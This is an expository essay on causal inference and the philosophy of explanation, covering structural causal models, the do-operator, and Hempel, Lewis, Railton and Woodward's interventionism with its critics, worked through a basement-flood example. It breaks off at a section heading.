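# Causal inference as explanation, and whether a cause with its own cause still explains

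## Causes, interventions and two ways of asking "why?" again

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that uses experiments or observational data to work out what causes what, and how large the effects are. Philosophers who study causal explanation ask what a person learns on hearing that one thing happened because of another. In both subjects, every cause that an explanation mentions has causes of its own, and every link between a cause and its effect contains smaller links, so any explanation leaves a good deal unexplained. Some philosophers, following James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, hold that a cause explains its effect regardless of what caused it or what smaller links connect the two. Others want an explanation to go back to the original cause or describe the underlying mechanism. Statisticians disagree about whether causal models can ever show why a particular outcome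 occurred.

A house has a basement below the water table. Groundwater seeps into a pit under the floor, and an electric pump removes it. One night a dry windstorm blows a tree onto a power line, the house loses electricity, the pump stops, and the basement floods. Why did the basement flood? It flooded because the power failed.

"The basement flooded because the power failed" is an ordinary and true explanation, and a listener can ask "why?" again in two directions, neither of which has an obvious end. The backward question is what caused the cause. The power failed because of the storm, the storm came out of a deep area of low pressure, and the low pressure arose from the previous week's weather. The downward question is how the cause produced its effect. The power cut flooded the basement by stopping the pump while the water kept coming. The pump stopped because its motor needs a current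 in its windings to make the magnetic field that turns the shaft.

The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon drew much the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he separated the "etiological" side of an explanation, which traces an event's causal history, from the "constitutive" side, which describes the mechanism inside it. The downward question mixes intermediate events with parts. The pump's stopping is an event between the power cut and the flood. The windings and the shaft are parts of the pump, and most writers on mechanisms hold that a part does not cause the whole it belongs to. Someone can therefore fill in the intermediate steps of a process without examining the machine's parts.

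### The flood as a causal model

Causal models go back to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Their building blocks are variables, things that can take different values. Let S be 1 if there is a storm on a given night and 0 if there is not. P records in the same way whether the power fails, M whether the pump stops and Y whether the basement floods. A causal graph joins the variables with arrows:

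S → P → M → Y

An arrow means that the first variable is a direct cause of the second, which is to say that it makes a difference by a route that passes through no other variable in the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that directness therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes. The power cut is a direct cause of the flood in a model without M, but adding M makes it an indirect cause, even though nothing in the basement has changed. M is then a mediator, a variable on the route from cause to effect. So one way to pursue the downward question is to add a variable.

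Suppose that the following probabilities hold for this house.

- A storm blows on one night in five: Pr(S) = 0.2.
- The power fails on half of storm nights and on one calm night in twenty: Pr(P | S) = 0.5 and Pr(P | not S) = 0.05.
- The basement floods with probability 0.8 if the power fails and 0.1 if it does not: Pr(Y | P) = 0.8 and Pr(Y | not P) = 0.1.

The storm brings no rain, so it affects the basement only through the power supply. On an average night the chance of a power cut is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14, and the chance of a flood is 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.1 = 0.198.

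A structural causal model goes further than the graph and gives one equation for each variable, showing how its direct causes and a noise term together fix its value. The noise term stands for everything outside the model that has an influence. If each U below is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, independently of the others, these equations yield the probabilities above:

- S := 1 if U_S is below 0.2, otherwise 0
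- P := 1 if U_P is below 0.05 + 0.45 × S, otherwise 0
- M := P
- Y := 1 if U_Y is below 0.1 + 0.7 × M, otherwise 0

U_Y might stand for how much water is in the ground that night, with lower values meaning more water. Below 0.1, more water arrives than the pump can lift, and the basement floods whether or not the power fails. Between 0.1 and 0.8, it floods only if the pump stops. Above 0.8, it stays dry either way. Other equations would fit the same probabilities but could imply different things about one particular flood.

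The equations use := because they run one way only. McDonald explains in *Causal Models and Metaphysics* that each equation describes what happens to the left-hand variable when somebody changes a variable on the right, not the reverse. Stopping the pump with a spanner does not put out the street lights, although reading M := P as ordinary algebra would suggest that it does.

*Causal Inference* (2025) compares structural equations with two alternatives, causal graphs and potential outcomes. The potential outcomes notation lists what would happen to each unit under each treatment. The paper leaves out the statistician Philip Dawid's decision-theoretic approach, which uses neither structural equations nor claims about what would have happened otherwise.

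### Seeing a power cut and making one

In a stock example from the literature on causation, low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms. A low reading is therefore reasonable evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not cause one. Because the reading and the storm are joint effects of air pressure, the correlation between them disappears when someone sets the needle independently of the weather.

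Causal modellers express the difference with the do-operator. Pr(Y | X) is the probability of Y among the cases where X is observed to hold. Pr(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone makes X hold. To calculate it, the modeller replaces the equation for X with the chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this removes all the arrows that point into X. *Explaining, and Explaining Away, Inequality*, a lecture from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a drug company. Doctors who receive more visits from the company's sales staff prescribe more of its drugs, but the staff may be visiting doctors who would have prescribed them anyway. The company can estimate Pr(Y | X) from its records, but it needs Pr(Y | do(X)) to know whether the visits increase prescriptions.

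In the flood model the contrast shows up as soon as one reasons backward. Learning that the power is out raises the probability of a storm from 0.2 to 0.1 / 0.14, or about 0.71. Switching the power off at the street leaves it at 0.2. Forward from the intervention, the results are these:

| Change made from outside | Chance of a power cut | Chance of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Storm made to happen | 0.50 | 0.45 |
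| Storm prevented | 0.05 | 0.135 |
| Power switched off | 1 | 0.80 |
| Power kept on | 0 | 0.10 |

The total effect of one variable on another is the difference that such a change makes through all routes combined. For the power cut it is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. For the storm it is 0.45 − 0.135 = 0.315, which is also the storm's effect on the power supply (0.45) multiplied by the power supply's effect on the basement (0.7). These changes are hypothetical, so the theory applies even to a storm, which nobody can start or prevent.

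A direct effect is the effect that remains when the mediators are held fixed. If the pump runs from a battery, so that M stays at 0, the chance of a flood is 0.1 with or without a power cut. Relative to this set of variables, the power cut therefore has no direct effect on the flood. The storm has no direct effect either once P is fixed. The ordinary conditional probabilities also show this, since the chance of a flood given a power cut is 0.8 whether or not there was a storm. The power cut is said to screen off the storm from the flood, but the storm still has a total effect of 0.315.

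The changes have to be surgical, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts it. An intervention on P, in the sense Woodward made precise, is a change that affects the flood, if at all, only through P. A vandal who cuts off the power by turning a hose on the fuse box in the basement has not intervened on P, because the hose also adds water to the basement directly. In the encyclopedia's own example, an experimenter who gives patients a useless drug may still help them through their belief in it, so their recovery doesn't show that the drug works.

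Rain would spoil the simple arithmetic. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that storms are wet and add 0.2 to the chance of a flood, so that it is 0.9 in a storm and 0.7 in calm weather with the power off, and 0.3 and 0.1 with the power on. The storm is now a confounder, a common cause of the power cut and the flood. Among nights with a power cut the basement floods 84% of the time, and among other nights 12%, a gap of 0.72. Part of that gap is rain. To remove it, one works out the effect separately for storm nights and calm nights and then averages over how common each is:

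Pr(Y | do(P)) = Pr(Y | P, S) × Pr(S) + Pr(Y | P, not S) × Pr(not S)

This gives 0.74 with the power off and 0.14 with it on, so the effect is 0.60. According to the Carnegie Mellon lecture, the variables adjusted for must block every path between cause and outcome that starts with an arrow into the cause, and none of them may be an effect of the cause. Adjusting for the pump would break the second condition and remove the effect being measured.

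All of these figures describe what happens in general. "Power cuts flood basements" is a general claim, like "drowsy driving causes crashes". "Tuesday's power cut flooded this basement" is a single-case claim, like "the drought caused the famine". A general claim can be true when a matching single-case claim is false. If Tuesday was so wet that U_Y stood at 0.05, the basement would have flooded even with the pump running, so the single-case claim would be false and the general claim would still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) reports a prominent view that these are two different relations, and a rival view that general claims only generalise over single cases. McDonald notes that the same set of equations can describe a whole population or the various ways a single situation might have gone. Which of the two the numbers describe will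 matter a great deal to statisticians who separate the effects of causes from the causes of effects.

### Why a good prediction can fail to explain

For much of the twentieth century, the leading theory of explanation made no special use of causes. *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (Hempel, 1965) gave the theory its fullest form. On its deductive-nomological or "covering-law" model, to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature that the deduction needs. A standard example is deriving Mars's later position from Newton's laws and the planet's present position and speed. The deduction explains the event by showing that it was to be expected. Where the laws are statistical, Hempel required instead that the premises make the event highly probable.

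The flood example already has this problem. A power cut passes Hempel's test because it makes a flood 80% likely. A storm fails because it makes a flood only 45% likely, which is less than even, although it more than triples the chance of one. The test measures how predictable the flood was rather than what caused it.

The better-known objection concerns a flagpole. Light travels in straight lines, so a pole of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan θ when the sun is at angle θ above the horizon. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. The same law also lets one deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height. Both deductions satisfy Hempel's conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific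 Explanation* sets out. It also gives Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. It is true that men who take the pills do not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason he does not.

Considering interventions resolves both cases. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but washing out the shadow with a lamp leaves the pole ten metres high. If the man stops taking the pills, he still does not become pregnant. The water in the basement is like the shadow. Finding it on the floor raises the probability that the power failed from 0.14 to about 0.57, but the water did not cause the power cut.

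Bas van Fraassen, who held that what counts as an explanation depends on context, resisted this conclusion. He told a story about a tower whose builder chose its height so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length, so the shadow seems to explain the height after all. Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied that the builder's wish for the shadow explains the height, and the wish came before the tower. That seems right, and it means that explanation still runs from cause to effect.

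Hempel reasonably worried about simply adding causes to the theory, because he thought the notion of a cause itself needed explaining. Michael Scriven objected that someone can explain a spilt inkwell by saying that a knock of the knee against the desk caused it, without citing a law. Hempel answered that anyone who says "caused" implicitly claims that there is a law. Perhaps so, but the speaker can still know that the knock caused the spill without being able to state the law, just as the owner of the basement knows about the power cut and nothing about motors.

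### Explanation as information about a history

If explaining an event means citing its causes, there is an immediate regress, which is where the philosopher David Lewis starts in *Causal Explanation* (1986). His example is a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. Each of these has its own causes, which are also causes of the crash, and those have causes in turn. Lewis writes of such histories that "the only question is whether they are infinite or merely enormous". They are also dense, since a swerve, a skid and a foot on the brake come between the blind corner and the crash, and further causes come between any two of those.

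Lewis proposes that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The information may name one cause, trace a chain, or describe the general kind of process at work. It may even be negative, as when someone says that a CIA man's presence at a sudden death was just a coincidence. If one person blames a crash on the bald tyre, another on the drink and a third on the driver's bad upbringing, they need not contradict one another, since each has picked out the part of the history that matters for some purpose.

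On this view, a cause with its own cause still explains, because no explanation could be complete. Hempel compared an incomplete causal statement to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replies that the treasure is more like coins scattered over the sea floor by a shipwreck, where each coin is worth having and is also a clue to where others lie. Even a full covering-law deduction would give only part of the causal history, leaving out earlier and intermediate causes.

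A drawback is that an event's causal history includes a great deal. Lewis counts the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother as part of the history of the crash, and by the same reasoning the laying of the basement's foundations is part of the history of the flood. He accepts this. For him, the choice of which causes to mention depends on what the listener wants to know and does not already know. He also assumes that anything linked to an event by a chain of causes is itself one of its causes, which other philosophers dispute.

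*Probability, Explanation, and Information* (Railton 1981) develops a similar idea with more attention to lower levels. Peter Railton suggests that every event has an "ideal explanatory text". For an ordinary causal process, this text would describe every node and link in the network leading up to the event, together with the mechanisms and the derivations of all the laws. It would extend back through every cause and down through every level, from the pump to the motor to the electrons. It would be infinite if time had no beginning or can be divided without end. Scientists' ideal is to be able to fill in any part of the text that someone asks about, not to write all of it. They divide the work, so a chemist need not care where the reagents came from, while a cosmologist may care mostly about such origins.

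An actual explanation succeeds to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about the ideal text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because there is uranium in that rock" reduces it somewhat, and a textbook account of radioactive decay reduces it much more. Railton therefore treats explanation as a matter of degree, whereas Hempel set a threshold that an explanation had to meet. Why-questions can also legitimately come to an end. If a process is a matter of pure chance, the ideal text gives only the probability of the outcome, and a theory's most basic laws cannot be derived within that theory.

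Railton's account shows that an unfinished explanation can still explain, but it does less to show which unfinished explanation is better. He concedes that he has no adequate theory of explanatory information, and that on his account even the remark that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long would count as very slightly explanatory. "There was a storm" and "the pump stopped" are both extracts from the ideal text for the flood, and the idea of such a text gives us no reason to rank one above the other.

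### Why this rather than that

The ranking depends partly on the question. Lewis asks why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. A good answer is that Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and good philosophy is also part of the history, but it would have been part of the history of going to Oxford too, so it does not answer the question. An answer to a contrastive why-question has to distinguish the actual history from the one that would have led to the alternative. Van Fraassen's theory includes the same idea as a "contrast class", the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. Someone who asks why a conductor is warped may want to know why this one is warped while that one is straight, or why it is warped now when it was straight before.

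Suppose the owner asks why the basement flooded on Tuesday rather than on Monday. The power cut is a good answer, and so is the storm, if Monday was calm and the lights stayed on. If the owner instead asks why this basement flooded rather than the one next door, neither answer helps, because the neighbour lost power in the same storm. The answer may be that the neighbour's pump has a battery. The causal facts are the same for both questions but the correct answers differ, which explains many apparent disagreements about what "the" cause was. The point is modest, and according to the encyclopedia's survey of twentieth-century theories, older accounts can accept it without difficulty, since a contrast only states more exactly what needs explaining.

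Contrasts also show the limits of explanation. Lewis and Railton agree that one can explain a chance event by describing the process and the odds, but cannot explain why it happened rather than its alternative, because the history leading up to either outcome would be the same. In the flood model, one basement in five stays dry through a power cut. If two identical houses lose power and only one floods, whether we can explain why that one flooded and the other didn't depends on what the noise term U_Y stands for. There is no explanation if it stands for pure chance, but if it stands for unmeasured groundwater, there is an explanation that the model leaves out.

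## The interventionist view that a caused cause is still a cause

For Lewis and Railton, explaining the flood means giving information about its history. Woodward begins from what would happen if part of that history changed. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), his fullest statement of interventionism, X causes Y when changing X in the right way would change Y. Whether power cuts flood the basement then depends on whether it would flood with the power off and stay dry with the power on. What causes the power cuts is a separate question. Much of the theory specifies what counts as changing X "in the right way".

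### The four conditions

Woodward's test uses an intervention variable, I, which stands for whatever process changes X. McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, sets out the conditions that I must meet if it is to show whether X causes Y:

1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch for X's other causes. When I takes certain values, X depends on I alone.
3. Any causal route from I to Y goes through X.
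4. I is statistically independent of every other cause of Y that reaches Y by a route avoiding X.

Suppose that an electrician tosses a coin at the house every evening, disconnecting the supply on heads and connecting a generator on tails. The first condition holds because the coin determines whether the house has power. The second holds because the weather no longer affects the power. The house is dark on heads and lit on tails, whether or not there is a storm. The electrician adds no water to the basement, and the coin is unrelated to the state of the ground. The basement floods with probability 0.8 on heads and 0.1 on tails, so the effect is 0.7.

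Now suppose the electrician stops tossing the coin and instead looks at the garden, disconnecting the house on the wetter half of nights. The third condition still holds, but the fourth fails. In the flood model, these are the nights on which U_Y is below 0.5, and without the pump the basement floods on every one of them. On the drier half, with the generator running, it never floods. The power now seems to make a difference of 1 rather than 0.7.

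An older tradition tied causation to human agency. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. But the electrician who studies the garden acts freely and still gets the wrong figure. Woodward, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these theories, makes the same objection with an experimenter who freely sets a barometer to match the air pressure. On his account, what matters is how the change was caused, whether or not a person caused it. A squirrel that shorts out the fuse box at random would do as well as an electrician who tosses a coin. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, think it makes perfect sense to talk of intervening on the mass of a quark to see how the mass of the proton changes.

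Woodward later relaxed the second condition, following work by Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines on "soft" interventions, which change X without severing it from its usual causes. Suppose the electrician fits a weak fuse on randomly chosen nights, and it blows half the time whatever the weather. Storms still cause power cuts on those nights, because the chance of a power cut is 0.75 in a storm and 0.525 in a calm. Overall, the weak fuse raises the chance of a power cut from 0.14 to 0.57 and the chance of a flood from 0.198 to 0.499. Dividing the second rise by the first, 0.301 by 0.43, gives 0.7 again.

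### Why the cause of the cause drops out

Under the first condition, an intervention on X is a cause of X. A variable can therefore pass Woodward's test only if something could cause it, in a broad sense of "could." So having a cause cannot disqualify a variable from being a cause.

The second condition then removes the usual causes from the calculation. When the electrician's coin settles whether there is power, the storm's arrow into P disappears, and any remaining difference between nights with and without power is due to the power alone. The storm still causes ordinary power cuts, but the test doesn't measure that. Since the power cut screens off the storm from the flood, the power cut's effect is 0.7 whether a storm brought down the line or a lorry hit a pole.

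Changing the storms shows the same thing. The first row of this table describes the house as it is, and each other row changes one fact upstream of the power cut.

| Circumstances | Chance of a power cut | Chance of a flood | Effect of a storm on the flood | Effect of a power cut on the flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The house as it is | 0.14 | 0.198 | 0.315 | 0.7 |
| A storm every night | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.315 | 0.7 |
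| An older line that fails in 90% of storms | 0.22 | 0.254 | 0.595 | 0.7 |
| A buried line that storms cannot reach | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.7 |

The storm's effect is always 0.7 times its effect on the power supply, so it depends on the state of the line. Burying the line makes storms harmless and power cuts rarer, but each power cut is just as dangerous.

The exception is that a cause's own cause does matter when it also affects the outcome by another route. Suppose that storms bring so much rain that the basement floods nine times in ten whether or not the pump runs. A power cut then makes no difference on storm nights and a difference of 0.7 on calm ones, an average of 0.56 across all nights. Woodward accepts that an effect can depend on the background in this way, and he suggests defining it relative to the values of the other causes. The storm matters here because its rain reaches the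 basement. Its role in causing the power cut is irrelevant, since the same rain from a storm that spared the power line would have done the same.

Lewis met the same need differently. He analysed causation by asking what would have happened without the cause. If the only way to imagine the power staying on were to imagine no storm, then everything else the storm did, such as blowing slates off the roof, would seem to depend on the power cut. He therefore imagined the power staying on through a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws of nature that leaves the earlier weather as it was. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, acknowledges that an intervention similarly makes the cause independent of its ordinary history, but he describes interventions in causal terms, which Lewis had hoped to avoid.

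### Total, direct and contributing causes

Woodward distinguishes several meanings of "X causes Y". X is a total cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. The storm and the power cut are both total causes of the flood, with effects of 0.315 and 0.7 respectively.

X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value. X can therefore be a direct cause even if it affects Y only when the other variables have certain values. Eberhardt's *Direct Cause* gives the example of a car's fuel. A full tank makes no difference to whether the engine starts if the battery is dead, but it does if the battery is charged, so fuel is a direct cause.

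The remaining notion is needed because a cause's effects along different routes can cancel. Suppose the town opens a sluice whenever a storm arrives, which drains the ground and lowers the chance of a flood by exactly 0.315. Storms now have no total effect on the basement, yet it would be odd to deny that a storm floods basements by way of the power supply. Someone could show this by holding the sluice shut and watching the storm raise the chance of a flood. Woodward calls the storm a contributing cause. X contributes to Y along a route if each link is a case of direct causation and some intervention on X would change Y while the variables off the route stay fixed. He adds the second requirement because he thinks a chain of direct causes can fail to carry any influence from one end to the other.

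### Explanation as an answer to "what if?"

From causes Woodward moves to explanation. An explanation, he holds, answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His 1997 paper takes the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. Physicists treat the wire as a row of tiny charges, apply Coulomb's law to each and add up the contributions. The strength of the field comes out as

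E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge on each unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Hempel would have counted this as an explanation because it deduces the field from a law. Woodward points to something else about it. The formula shows that the field would double if the charge doubled and halve if the distance doubled, and the same method gives the field that would result if someone coiled the wire up or replaced it with a sphere.

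The derivation also shows what the field does not depend on. Woodward's examples are whether the wire is copper or iron, and whether experimenter A or B made it. Who made the wire is part of its causal history. A physicist explains the field by the charge without saying how the charge got there, and this isn't considered a flaw in the explanation.

The same applies to the flood. The power failure raised the chance of a flood from 0.1 to 0.8, and the storm raised it from 0.135 to 0.45. Both pass Woodward's test as explanations of the flood, but they answer different questions. An owner who then asks why the power failed is asking about a different outcome. The answer, that a storm raises the chance of a power cut from 0.05 to 0.5, is a second explanation, and the first holds without it.

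Woodward takes the ability to answer a range of such questions to be both necessary and sufficient for explaining, so he doesn't need Hempel's laws. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it can't be used to predict the result of an intervention, because putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime. By contrast, an equation that relates a plant's height to water and fertiliser still gives the right answers over modest changes in both, even though it fails at 1,000 degrees and no one could list every condition under which it fails. Woodward calls this invariance, and thinks that explanations with a wider range of invariance are deeper. "Power cuts flood this basement" would stop being true if the owner bought a battery for the pump, but it can explain floods until then.

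That paper covers only general outcomes, such as a regularity or the average value of a quantity, not particular events such as Tuesday's flood.

### A first cause that nothing could change

Under Woodward's definition, an uncaused cause needs special treatment, although people who worry about caused causes usually suppose that an uncaused one has a stronger claim to be a cause. If nothing could bring about the first event in a chain, no process can satisfy the first condition, which requires an intervention to cause that event, and so the event seems unable to cause anything.

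Woodward himself raised this case, using a truly random event. *Taking Control* (Strandin 2020), a thesis on theories that connect causation with manipulation, gives a real example. Some devices produce random numbers from the radioactive decay of americium-241. As far as physicists know, no earlier state of the world fixes when an atom will emit an alpha particle, and nothing could make it emit one at a chosen moment. Yet the emission surely causes the number that appears on the screen.

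Woodward replies that the intervention need only be possible in a weak sense. We must have a coherent idea of the change and some basis for saying what would follow from it. An engineer who knows the circuit has such a basis, because she can say what number would appear if an emission came at a given moment. Woodward treats the moon and the tides the same way. Anything massive enough to shift the moon might disturb the oceans directly, which would violate the third condition, so a clean intervention on the moon may be physically impossible. But we can still use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon alone were further away.

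The computer scientist Judea Pearl has a simpler account, in which an intervention is only the change to the model that the do-operator describes. Nothing has to cause the change, so a first cause is no harder to handle than any other variable. Woodward objects that this version allows doubtful causal claims. Let X record whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard, and Y whether it is warm-blooded. Setting X in the model changes Y, but nobody has a coherent idea of turning a lizard into a kitten, and it is doubtful that being a kitten causes warm blood. Woodward's stricter version excludes such cases. For similar reasons, the statistician Paul Holland asked what someone means by saying that being female causes discrimination in hiring. An experimenter could try to change a person's sex or change what an employer believes about it, and these are different experiments.

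The hardest case is something like a true first cause, the complete state of the universe at an early moment. Pearl writes that "if you wish to include the whole universe in the model, causality disappears", since nothing remains outside the model to intervene. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger disagrees, because physicists can suppose a different initial state and use the laws of physics to calculate what follows. Woodward leaves the matter open.

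His reply does handle the cases of the random event and the moon. But, as Strandin observes, it weakens the link with manipulation that made the theory attractive, because it is unclear how an intervention that could never physically occur relates to the changes people actually make. In the case of the moon, Newton's theory seems to supply the whole answer, and the imagined intervention only shows which calculation to perform. This is a fair objection to the interventionist theory as an account of what causation is, but it doesn't favor first causes, since an ordinary power cut passes the test without an impossible intervention.

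### The regress of interventions

The philosopher Michael Strevens reviewed Woodward's book in 2007 and raised several objections that others have developed. One concerns how to apply its definitions. To learn from the electrician's coin whether power cuts cause floods, we must know that the coin controls the power, which by Woodward's definition means that an intervention on the coin would change the power. But to know that something is an intervention on the coin, we must know that it causes the coin to land as it does, which requires a further intervention on that intervention, and so on without end.

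Michael Baumgartner set out this regress in detail in 2009 and tried to block the obvious replies. If someone says we already know that coin tosses are good randomisers, that knowledge came either from applying Woodward's definitions, which restarts the regress, or from a rule of thumb. But a rule of thumb has to be checked against confirmed cases, and the regress prevents us from ever confirming one. Baumgartner concluded that, since we do recognise some interventions, we cannot understand causation the way Woodward proposes.

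Woodward answered part of this in 1997. An experimenter can test whether X causes Y without already knowing the answer, but needs other causal knowledge, about the process that changes X and about Y's other causes. Woodward accepts that "to test some causal claims we must assume the truth of others". He also holds that causal claims can be supported without an actual intervention, because observational data can support a claim about what an intervention would do.

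This leaves the question of where the first causal knowledge comes from. Victor Gijsbers and Leon de Bruin suggested in 2014 that it comes from acting. On their account, a child who pushes things over gains a primitive idea of bringing something about, and the interventionist notion is a refinement of that idea. Weinberger and colleagues look instead at what the world must be like for experiments to succeed. Many things in it are statistically independent, as successive coin tosses are of the temperature and share prices. If everything were correlated with everything else, nobody could randomise anything and experiments would teach us nothing. This helps explain why the coin is a good tool, but not how anyone first learned that it was.

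Baumgartner's argument therefore holds against interventionism as a complete method for discovering causes without prior causal knowledge, but it does not rule out the power cut as a cause. The regress concerns evidence for causal claims, and whether the basement would have stayed dry with the power on does not depend on how anyone finds out.

### The circle in the definitions

A related objection is that Woodward's account of what "cause" means is circular, because it explains causes by interventions and interventions by causes. He grants this, but says he never meant to define causation in non-causal terms. He argues that the circle is harmless because the conditions for X to cause Y mention the causes of X and the other causes of Y, but not whether X causes Y.

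Woodward also argues that a circular theory can still have content, since it can conflict with rival theories. Salmon and Phil Dowe held that a cause must be connected to its effect by a continuous physical process that carries something such as energy. On a simple version of that view, a gardener's failure to water a plant does not cause its death. Nor does the power cut cause the flood, because no energy passes from the broken line to the groundwater. The power cut stops something that would have kept the water out. Woodward's theory counts both as causes, because changing them would change the outcome. His verdict seems better, at least on the flood.

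Not all critics have accepted the defence. Clark Glymour called the definition of direct cause "ill-founded, not circular". Spelling out "the power cut causes the flood" requires a claim about what causes power cuts, which requires another causal claim in turn, and the definition never settles any of them by itself. Strandin argues that this makes the theory viciously circular as an account of what causal claims mean, and notes that *Making Things Happen* does offer necessary and sufficient conditions for them. He keeps a rule of inference that if Y changes under an intervention on X, then X causes Y. Peter Menzies asked whether switching off the power would flood the basement because power cuts cause floods, or whether power cuts count as causes of floods only because switching off the power would have that result. He found passages in Woodward that point to the first answer, but the book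 is ambiguous.

Woodward's later work moves away from the project that these critics attack. He describes causal thinking as a tool and asks what makes it useful. With Weinberger and Williams, he looks for the features of the world that make causal reasoning succeed, rather than something non-causal that makes causal claims true. This amounts to giving up on defining causation in non-causal terms, and on that point the critics have the stronger argument. A basement owner who wants to explain a flood loses little by this, since she already has causal knowledge, such as that switches control lights.

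### Causes relative to a choice of variables

Strevens also objected that Woodward makes causation depend on which variables someone chooses to include. People who eat salty food drink more bottled water and have more heart disease. If a researcher's model contains only bottled water and heart disease, and the researcher gets people to drink more by feeding them salt, heart disease will rise. Strevens argued that because the model has no variable for the harm salt does, feeding people salt counts as an intervention relative to that model, and bottled water counts as a cause of heart disease.

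In 2008 Woodward replied that only the representation of causes is relative to a set of variables. X is a contributing cause of Y, without qualification, if a model with at least one set of variables correctly represents it as one. This reply works only if adding variables to a model never removes a cause. Otherwise, a single model with too few variables would be enough to make bottled water count as a cause of harm.

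McCain defends Woodward by appealing to the third condition. The researcher intervenes by feeding people salt, so salt is in the model after all. If people drink a fixed amount of bottled water and only their salt intake varies, their rate of heart disease still changes. The salt affects the heart by a route that does not pass through the water, so feeding people salt does not count as an intervention on the water.

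Strevens had a harder version. Suppose that salty food leads people to drink either bottled water or red wine but never both, that salt hardens the arteries, and that wine protects the heart just enough to cancel the damage on average. In Strandin's numbers, salt raises the risk of heart disease by 0.2 through the arteries, but it also leads half of those who eat it to drink wine, which lowers the risk by 0.4. The average effect of salt is 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, so salt seems to qualify as an intervention on water drinking. But the risk rises by 0.2 among the people whom salt leads to drink water, so water wrongly appears to raise it. The solution is again to hold water drinking fixed. Salt then raises the risk by 0.2 if everyone drinks water, since nobody drinks wine, and lowers it by 0.2 if nobody can drink water, since every salt-eater drinks wine. Because salt affects the risk in both cases,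 it is not an intervention, even if the model leaves out wine and arteries.

A small model of Eberhardt's is a counterexample to McCain's further claim that adding variables can never reveal I to be a cause of Y when it was not one before. The model behaves like a faulty stairwell light with a switch at each end. The light is on with probability 0.8 if exactly one switch is up and 0.2 otherwise, and the top switch is up half the time. If the model leaves out the top switch, flipping the bottom one leaves the chance of light at 0.5, so the bottom switch does not count as a cause. Adding the top switch makes the bottom one a direct cause. This does little to help Strevens, because if bottled water has no influence on the heart, any change in heart disease that salt produces will also appear with the water held fixed, and that is enough to rule the salt out.

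Eberhardt's main example is more awkward for Woodward. The variables x, y and z form a chain, x → y → z, and the question is whether x also affects z directly. Two hidden variables also influence the chain. In 12% of cases, when y is present, a direct link from x lowers the chance of z from 0.8 to 0.65, and in another 18% it raises the chance from 0.8 to 0.9. The two changes cancel exactly, since 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.18 × 0.1. Randomising any one or two of x, y and z therefore gives the same results with the link as without it. So x is a direct cause of z relative to all five variables, but not relative to the three observed ones. One particular soft intervention on y would reveal the link without changing x, but Woodward's definition does not provide for this. Such exact cancellation is extremely rare, but near-cancellation would be enough to hide the link in a study of ordinary size.

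Woodward's 2008 wording can accommodate the example, because some set of variables does show the link. But it makes negative claims harder to establish. One suitable set of variables is enough to establish that X causes Y, while finding no effect relative to one set never quite establishes that X does not. Two research teams that measure different variables could reach opposite conclusions about x and z, and each could be right about its own set.

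Continuous processes raise a further difficulty for Woodward's revised definition. According to Strandin, Strevens pointed out that the definition amounts to causation relative to a model that contains every variable in the system, and that "every variable" may make no sense if physical processes are continuous. Between the power cut and the flood, the pump's shaft slows through every intermediate speed until the pump stops. If there is always another stage between any two, no stage is a direct cause of any other once the model includes them all. A contributing cause is linked to its effect by a chain of direct causes, so there would seem to be no causes at all.

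But Woodward requires only some suitable set of variables, not a complete one. For the power cut, S, P and Y are enough. Adding the pump or the shaft changes which causes count as direct, but the power cut's total effect on the flood stays at 0.7. The objection does rule out an absolute sense of "direct". The flood has a nearest cause only relative to a list of variables, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the last link in a chain is the one that explains.

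## Views that explain by the first cause in a chain, or by the last

Even if the last link in a chain depends on which variables are listed, someone who has settled on a list can still hold that the last cause on it is the one that explains the outcome. Others choose an early cause, or a deliberate act in the middle. Someone who says that the storm "didn't really" flood the basement may mean that the storm was not a cause of the flood, which is false in the flood model because a storm makes a flood more likely. Or she may mean that the storm was a cause but not the one to mention, which is a judgement about explanation and needs a different kind of argument.

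### The nearest cause and screening off

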